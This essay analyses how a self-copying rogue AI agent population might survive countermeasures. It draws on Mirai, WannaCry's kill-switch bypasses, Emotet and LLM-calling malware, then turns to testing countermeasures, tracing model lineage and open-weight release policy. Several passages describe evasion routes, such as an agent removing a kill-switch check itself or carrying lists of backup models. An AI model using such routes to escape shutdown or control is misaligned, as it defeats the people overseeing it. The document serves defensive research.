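Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common default passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traces its spread from a single internet address on 1 August 2016 to nearly 65,000 devices 20 hours later. In September it held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. People had already uploaded 24 different Mirai program files to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware, when Mirai's apparent author published the source code on a hacking forum on 30 September.

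Other people soon ran their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 clusters of control servers that shared no infrastructure, and 48 new password lists between November and February. There were probably fewer than 33 independent operators. In *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, Bursztein, who worked on the study, writes that three of the clusters attacked the same Minecraft servers, which suggests that the same people ran them.

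File counts are much higher. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) analysed more than 32,000 samples. But the same code produces a different file for each type of processor, so this total overstates the variety, as counting quantized copies of a model does.

One episode in the history of the Mirai botnet does look like survival through standing variation. In late November 2016, a new variant began to exploit a security hole in the remote-management system of home routers, and the number of infected devices rose to 600,000. The German provider Deutsche Telekom soon repaired its routers, and by 10 December infections in the affected European networks had fallen back. The repair did not affect variants that guessed passwords, and these persisted in South America and Southeast Asia. They existed before the repair, but they were the original form of Mirai, not a rare type that selection then favored.

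Mirai's variants didn't prevent a larger decline, to about 100,000 infected devices by late February 2017. The biggest losses were in a few networks, including Telefónica Colombia's, which had 98.5% fewer infected devices than in September 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that some network operators had acted. An operator that blocks the type of connection Mirai uses to try passwords stops every variant that enters that way, whichever passwords it tries.

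New variants did not reliably beat old ones either. The most active cluster, judging by traffic at a large American internet provider, showed no sign of having changed its program. Another cluster added new passwords very quickly but ranked only 19th of the 33 clusters. The variants were also competing for the same devices, and Mirai's code shut down rival malware, including other versions of Mirai.

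### WannaCry and its kill switch

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment. It broke out on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address before attacking, and stopped if it got an answer. Two British researchers, Marcus Hutchins and Jamie Hankins, registered the address the same day, which stopped most of the outbreak.

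All the original copies were the same file, so the population had no heritable variation that could help any of them escape. Copies on networks without internet access could still spread because they couldn't reach the address, but only because of where they happened to be. Their descendants would have stopped as soon as they landed on a computer with internet access.

New versions of WannaCry appeared within days. One used a different kill-switch address, which the researcher Matt Suiche registered. According to Suiche's *WannaCry*, this soon stopped the worm on about 10,000 machines in 76 countries. On 14 May, somebody uploaded to VirusTotal a version that ignored the kill switch, but nobody had yet seen it spreading.

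*WannaCry Aftershock* (Mackenzie, 2019) examined 5.1 million attempted WannaCry infections that the security company Sophos blocked in the last three months of 2018. The original file accounted for just 40 of them, while the most successful version, from 14 May 2017, accounted for 29%. The attempts involved 12,481 different files. Sophos obtained 2,725 of these files, which accounted for 97.8% of the attempts, and all 2,725 bypassed the kill switch.

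Some of the tiny edits deleted the web address or changed its last two letters, and others overwrote a few bytes so that the program skipped the check. Mackenzie concluded that people had altered the finished program instead of rebuilding it from source code, so the original creators probably weren't responsible. There is no evidence that any such copy existed before the researchers registered the address, so in evolutionary terms these were new mutations, and people made the first ones within two days.

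The 12,481 files also varied much less than their number suggests. The top three accounted for half of the attempts, and the top ten for two-thirds. These shares imply an effective number of files of at most about nine. The top three differed only in how somebody had disabled the kill switch.

In all the files that Sophos obtained, the archive that held the encryption program was also damaged, so they spread without encrypting anything. This may have helped them last, because a victim whose files still open has little reason to investigate. They also gave computers some protection from the original WannaCry, which skips machines that already have a copy.

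None of these variants could infect a computer that had Microsoft's patch for the security hole, released two months before the outbreak. Thousands of files therefore shared one weakness, and they survived because many owners never installed the patch. The original also survived in a dormant form. Hankins said the kill switch prevented about 60 million activations in June 2019 alone, so someone still had to keep its web address running two years after the outbreak.

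### Emotet's return

Emotet began in 2014 as malware that stole banking details and later became a service that installed other criminals' malware for a fee. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (27 January 2021) announced that authorities in eight countries had taken control of Emotet's infrastructure, which included several hundred servers.

On some of Emotet's servers, the police replaced the malware with their own file, which infected computers would download at their next scheduled update. The file cut each computer's link to Emotet's operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected since April 2020. On 25 April, a clean-up led by German police removed Emotet from the machines, according to NetSec.News.

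Emotet's code changed each time it ran, which made it hard for antivirus programs to recognise. But every version took orders and updates from the same group of servers, so these changes gave no protection once the police controlled the servers. A few leftover emails still went out in the weeks after the takedown, but Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, reports seeing no new Emotet after that until 15 November.

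Analysts monitoring another botnet, TrickBot, had seen the first signs the evening before, when it tried to download a file that their systems identified as Emotet. The file's timestamp indicated that it had been compiled 36 minutes earlier, according to cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021). It hid its code similarly to the old version but encrypted its traffic differently. G DATA (2021) also found similarities in the code and concluded that Emotet's own botnet had apparently been destroyed for good. *Erneuter Versand von Emotet-Spam* (2021), from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, likewise described a new variant and a new botnet.

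Emotet came back because somebody with the old code, or good knowledge of it, changed the program and released it through machines that TrickBot had already infected. Its return didn't depend on running copies that had resisted the police file. A rogue population could return in the same way after every running agent had gone, if someone had kept its files and wanted to start again. The public store would make this easier because it would still hold the model.

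### The monoculture argument in reverse

Security researchers have long debated whether variety protects computers from worms. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that dependence on Microsoft Windows had created a monoculture, in which one attack could reach nearly every computer. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, which corresponds to an effective number of about 1.1 systems. They wrote that extra computers help when one breaks down at random, but that protection against a worm that can infect the extra ones too requires different kinds of computer.

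The same argument applies to attacking programs. If they are all identical, one defence can work against all of them, as one did against every original copy of WannaCry that had an internet connection.

The main criticism of the original argument was that variety costs money and may add little safety. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines limit the number of aircraft types they fly, even though a design fault could ground a whole fleet, because standard equipment is cheaper to buy and maintain. Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, later accepted much of this criticism. He argued in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that one system set up by experts can be far safer than two that their administrators know less well. Computers with the same operating system also differ in their firewalls, updates and settings, which partly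 explains why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

Schneier also argued that a second operating system adds little variety while giving attackers another set of security holes to try. This objection is much weaker for a rogue population, because a company is harmed if any of its systems fails, whereas a population survives if any of its variants does. If each system has an independent 10% chance of a break-in, running two instead of one raises the company's chance of at least one break-in from 10% to 19%. If each variant has an independent 10% chance of surviving a countermeasure, having two instead of one raises the population's chance of survival by the same amount.

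The developers who train the publicly available models would also bear most of the cost of producing variety. Differences in firewalls and settings might protect some identical agents from a countermeasure, but only because of where they happened to be running, as with the WannaCry copies that had no internet access.

### Malware that calls a language model

Criminals and spies have begun to use malware that sends requests to a language model while it runs. In June 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group found the Russian state hacking group APT28 using a program called PromptSteal. The program posed as an image generator while, in the background, it prompted a model to write commands for collecting information from the victim's computer. CircleID calls this the first known case of malware querying an outside language model in a real operation.

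Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* reports that PromptSteal used one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face's online service. Its reliance on an open model worried Google's analysts, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). Google can close accounts that misuse its Gemini models, but it has no such control over Qwen. Hugging Face could still refuse PromptSteal's requests, which it could not do to a program that carried its own weights.

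Other programs depend on a model in different ways. CircleID describes one that uses the latest version of Gemini to rewrite its own code and avoid detection. It gets a new model whenever Google releases one, but it can't choose which, and Google could cut off every copy. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports more malware that requests code from Gemini as it runs. QuietVault, which steals developers' login tokens, instead uses AI tools it finds on the victim's computer, so it may work with different models on different machines, but a copy doesn't take those tools with it.

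Attackers' use of AI has grown quickly. By May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described it as industrial in scale, though that covers people who use models to find security holes as well as malware that calls a model. It is unclear whether any malware outside tests can switch to another model by itself when it loses access to the first. The experimental worm from Toronto ran a single model.

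A programmer could add this ability fairly easily, perhaps with just a list of backup addresses and model names. Every copy would then carry the list before any countermeasure began. But if all the backups were online services, they would protect the malware only until the companies running them cooperated.

### Where the comparison fails

People wrote nearly all the useful variants of earlier worms and botnets. A stalled copy of WannaCry could not diagnose the problem, so somebody had to edit the code to get past its kill switch. Emotet could automatically change how its code looked, but not which servers it took commands from. An AI agent might read a news report about a kill switch and remove the check itself, so a rogue population may be able to produce new variants or fetch replacement parts faster than the malware cases suggest.

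The record may also overstate how easily AI agents would survive. Mirai ran on security cameras, and WannaCry lasted for years on neglected office computers. Far fewer machines can run a capable model, so an agent that carries its own model has fewer machines to hide on.

Human help also depends on what the helpers want. Mirai's operators could sell attacks on websites, and Emotet's could charge other criminals for access to infected computers. People would have less reason to repair a rogue AI population that nobody controlled. But the people who removed WannaCry's kill switch kept the worm spreading even though the ransomware in their versions was broken and earned them nothing.

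## Can defenders use the same public variety?

Anyone can download the public models and agent scaffolds, so defenders could test a countermeasure on most of the known model families before using it against a rogue AI population, find out which variants survive, and improve it. Doctors can't test an antibiotic this thoroughly, because no laboratory has a sample of every strain that might survive it. Nobody has published a large-scale test of this kind on AI models. The nearest is probably the 2025 experiment in which Lee and colleagues tried four stop signals on five models.

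### Testing a countermeasure on the store

Testers would first have to choose which models to include. If they drew repositories at random, they would get mostly relatives of a few popular models. With 20 draws, they would have a 67% chance of missing a family that makes up 2% of the store. They would do better to take a few models from every family, such as the base model, a 4-bit copy and a fine-tune without safety training. A few models can represent a family because relatives share weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Tan and colleagues that attack prompts tuned on a base model work better on its derivatives than prompts tuned on unrelated models.

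Sorting public models into families takes some work because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent, according to a count that *modelDNA* cites. The tool it describes can identify a typical 7-billion-parameter model's family from its weights in about two minutes. At that speed, one computer would need about 17 hours to sort the roughly 500 models that might be able to copy themselves, and more than 11 years to sort all three million repositories.

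The next step is to weight each family by its viability, because stopping a model that could never have copied itself achieves nothing. If $v_i$ is the share of family $i$'s attempts that produce a working copy, and $s_i$ is the share of its runs that the countermeasure stops, the weighted result is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i v_i s_i}{\sum_i v_i}.$$

Suppose a countermeasure stops every run of two weak families, which copy themselves in 5% and 2% of attempts, but only half the runs of a strong one, which succeeds in 33%. On a plain average across families, it stops 83% of runs, but weighting each family by its copying success rate lowers the figure to 59%. Testers should also report the worst result for any viable family, since one surviving family is enough to restart a population.

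Defenders would need many test runs of each variant. If a countermeasure stops a variant in all 100 runs, the true survival rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), which would leave 300 of 10,000 agents.

Testers would then examine the survivors. Some will have survived by luck, which testers can check by letting the survivors make copies and repeating the test on those copies. If 5% of the original agents survived and 5% of the copies do too, luck is the likely explanation, but if 90% of the copies survive, they have inherited something useful, perhaps a note in a memory file. Testers could then look for it by comparing the survivors' models, precisions, scaffolds and notes. If all the survivors used the same scaffold, for example, a second countermeasure aimed at that scaffold might stop them.

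If testers keep adjusting a countermeasure until it stops every model in the test, it may work only on those models. They should therefore leave some model families out while adjusting it, then test it on those families at the end. The results would be the best available estimate of how well the countermeasure would work on an untested family. Some countermeasures could do very poorly. The disruptive text described earlier, for example, hardly worked outside the model family its makers had tuned it on.

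### What the test would miss

Even a large test could not include every combination. Testing 24 families, four precisions and five scaffolds, with 100 runs of each combination, would take 48,000 runs. At an hour per run, 100 machines would need 20 days. Agents also rewrite their own notes as they work, so there is no complete list of variants to test.

Some models are not in the store. A criminal group, for example, may have fine-tuned a model and never uploaded it. If the base model is public, test results for its other derivatives would be a reasonable but uncertain guide. If somebody stole the weights of a closed model, only its developer could have tested it in advance, but the developer could share the results without sharing the weights.

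The test would also go out of date as developers released new models. Testing one new family against one countermeasure would take 2,000 runs under the same assumptions, or 20 hours on 100 machines, so defenders could probably keep up with the important releases if somebody paid for the testing.

The people who release rogue agents can download the same models as defenders. If they also have the countermeasure, they can run the same test and pick a variant that survives. They could easily obtain a scanner installed on millions of computers, but it would be hard for them to test variants against a planned seizure of servers.

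### Identifying a model's ancestor from its weights

Lineage tracing compares the weights of two models to find out whether one descends from the other or both descend from a third. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use a pattern that survives fine-tuning and compression. Most language models are stacks of blocks, and each block adds a correction to its input. Thakur and Khoury multiply the weight matrices inside a block to get one square matrix $M$, and split it into two parts:

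$$M = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}I + E.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathrm{tr}(M)$ is the sum of $M$'s diagonal entries, and $d$ is the number of rows. Training produces the $I$ part in all models of this design, so it doesn't indicate ancestry. The remainder $E$ is specific to one model and its relatives. The lineage score is the average similarity between two models' remainders, and the models count as related if they score higher than any pair known to be independent.

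In a test on small models, true descendants scored at least 0.855 and unrelated models scored at most 0.004. Among public models, the official chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995 against its base model. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on program code, scored 0.336. Seven models that other developers had trained separately with the same architecture scored below 0.001.

Somebody could try to disguise a model by shuffling its neurons, which changes the file but not the model's behaviour. Shuffling doesn't affect the score, because each entry of $M$ is a sum over neurons and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Deliberate retraining is a bigger problem because it can lower the score. In an experiment on small networks, lowering the score to the detection threshold reduced performance by only 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

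*modelDNA* takes samples from the same positions in two model files and combines four kinds of comparison. It identified the correct parent for all 13 real models in its main test and made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the false-match rate could still be almost 3%, so a scanner that automatically deleted every match might destroy many unrelated files. The method also works on compressed models. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. But modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

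Distant ancestors are harder to identify. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting 97% of true relationships among Llama 3.1 models and 99% among Qwen2.5 models, with false positive rates of 2% and 1%. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, however, a model's typical similarity to an ancestor fell from about 0.85 for a parent to 0.55 for a grandparent and 0.42 for a great-grandparent. The longest lineages on Hugging Face have far more generations than that.

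### What tracing could reveal about a running agent

All three methods need the suspect's weights, which defenders would not have if they saw only an agent's messages or network traffic. Ogawa and colleagues avoid needing the weights by measuring the probability a model assigns to a given answer. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's answers, and later descendants inherit part of the increase. The method picked the right parent 74% of the time with the original training examples and 56% with similar ones, compared with about 17% for guessing. But it requires a list of the tasks that people fine-tuned the models on, as well as the probability of each token, which a rogue agent has no reason to provide.

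| What defenders have | What they could learn about the model |
|---|---|
| The weight file from a captured machine | Its family, usually within minutes |
| A model that reports token probabilities | A rough guess at its parent |
| Only messages or network traffic | Nothing reliable from these methods |
| An agent that uses a company's hosted model | The company can check its own records |

A captured model file would be most useful if defenders had already tested its model family, because they could look up which countermeasures work on it. They would still need to examine the scaffold and instruction files separately. Tracing can't detect distillation, so the Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers would look like any other Qwen derivative, even if it behaved more like R1.

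Defenders can learn little about the rest of the population from one captured machine. If they captured 20 machines at random and all of them ran the same family, other families could still account for up to 14% of the agents. Real captures would also be biased, since defenders would tend to find the least cautious agents first.

### Removing models or delaying their release

Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Suppose that one downloader in a thousand would post the model elsewhere. If 100 people had downloaded it, there would be about a 10% chance that it would reappear. If 10,000 had, it would almost certainly reappear. Deletion therefore works best on models that few people have downloaded.

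A temporary block could still help during an attack on a rogue population. In the earlier example of a three-day shutdown, a block that cut the daily switching rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave three agents with new models instead of about 300. It would not affect agents that already carried a different model, and legitimate users would lose access for those three days.

Staged release is an earlier measure, in which a developer offers a model as an online service, or gives the weights to selected testers, before publishing the weights. Defenders could use the delay to test their countermeasures, and the developer could still withhold the weights if the results were alarming. However, developers risk a rival publishing first. Many also earn little from open models, which leaves less money for long safety tests. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* quotes Mozilla's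 figures that open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue.

### China's draft export controls

Several of the most important open-weight developers are Chinese, so China's rules could affect the public supply of models more than most countries' rules. From June 2026, Chinese officials held closed talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

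The published draft is much milder. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and agents, to its list of controlled exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports how the ministry would treat different cases.

| Case | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology that is already open source or in published papers | No control |
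| New open-source release of controlled AI technology | A nearly automatic licence |
| Foreign access to a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | No control |
| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | A licence, with a simpler procedure for a company's own cloud |
| Technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI | Export ban |

The comment period closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media account quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as saying companies "can continue with their commercialization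 efforts as usual".

The draft would therefore remove nothing that is already public and would hardly slow new releases, but it would give the government a record of them and a way to stop them later. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) says Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow of models but is not doing so. According to the Sinica Podcast, Washington is moving to limit the spread of Chinese models into the United States.

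Stopping the leading supplier might not make new models less varied. If Qwen disappeared from the February 2026 figures for new derivatives and the other families kept their relative sizes, the effective number of families would rise from two to four, because no single family would dominate. There would, however, be fewer good models.

### Whether to restrict open-weight releases

The main argument for restriction is that a release is permanent and open to everyone. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights for cyber attacks. The Chinese ministry gives a similar reason for its controls, saying that non-state groups could use AI-written malware against critical infrastructure (a concern also reported in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026) and that AI must stay under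 human control. The copying tests and the malware that called Qwen, described earlier, give this worry some support.

A new release may give a rogue population a model that copies itself more reliably than older ones, and the model may also belong to a new family with different weaknesses. Withholding it would prevent both only if no other developer published something similar.

Supporters of openness reply that defenders need the weights too. Defenders could not run the test described above on models they can't download, and they would have nothing to compare a captured file with when tracing its lineage. Ogawa and colleagues mention that a 2026 method for finding hidden backdoors in fine-tuned models works less well without the base model's weights. Kim and colleagues' 2025 study of shared errors relied on answers from hundreds of models. The Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for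 openness, stresses that users can audit and modify open models, but concedes that they can't do so fully when developers withhold training data and code.

Defenders can also benefit from running several different models. Suppose a company uses two AI monitors, each of which misses 10% of intrusions. An alarm from either is enough, so only one of the variants has to work, as in a rogue population. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% of intrusions. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, which is still clearly better than one monitor alone. A second copy of the same model might add almost nothing.

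Restricting open models could leave defenders dependent on a few companies. A hospital that relies on a closed model loses it as soon as the supplier or its government withdraws access, while one that has downloaded an open model can keep using it. Open models also put pressure on prices. Webster notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper competitors that customers can run themselves. But defenders who use open models still depend on the developers. The Straits Times warns that a Chinese cut-off could be devastating for start-ups and research institutions abroad that have come to rely on China's open models. They would keep their current copies but get no better ones. When many organisations build on the same few base models, they also inherit the same design decisions and any weaknesses.

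The case for restricting models that thousands of people already hold is weak, because deleting them would hinder law-abiding testers more than people who want to misuse them. The case is much stronger for an unreleased model that is small enough to run on ordinary machines and can copy itself reliably. Giving security researchers such a model a few weeks before everyone else would preserve most of the benefits of openness, provided the researchers used the time to test countermeasures and the developer was willing to cancel the release.
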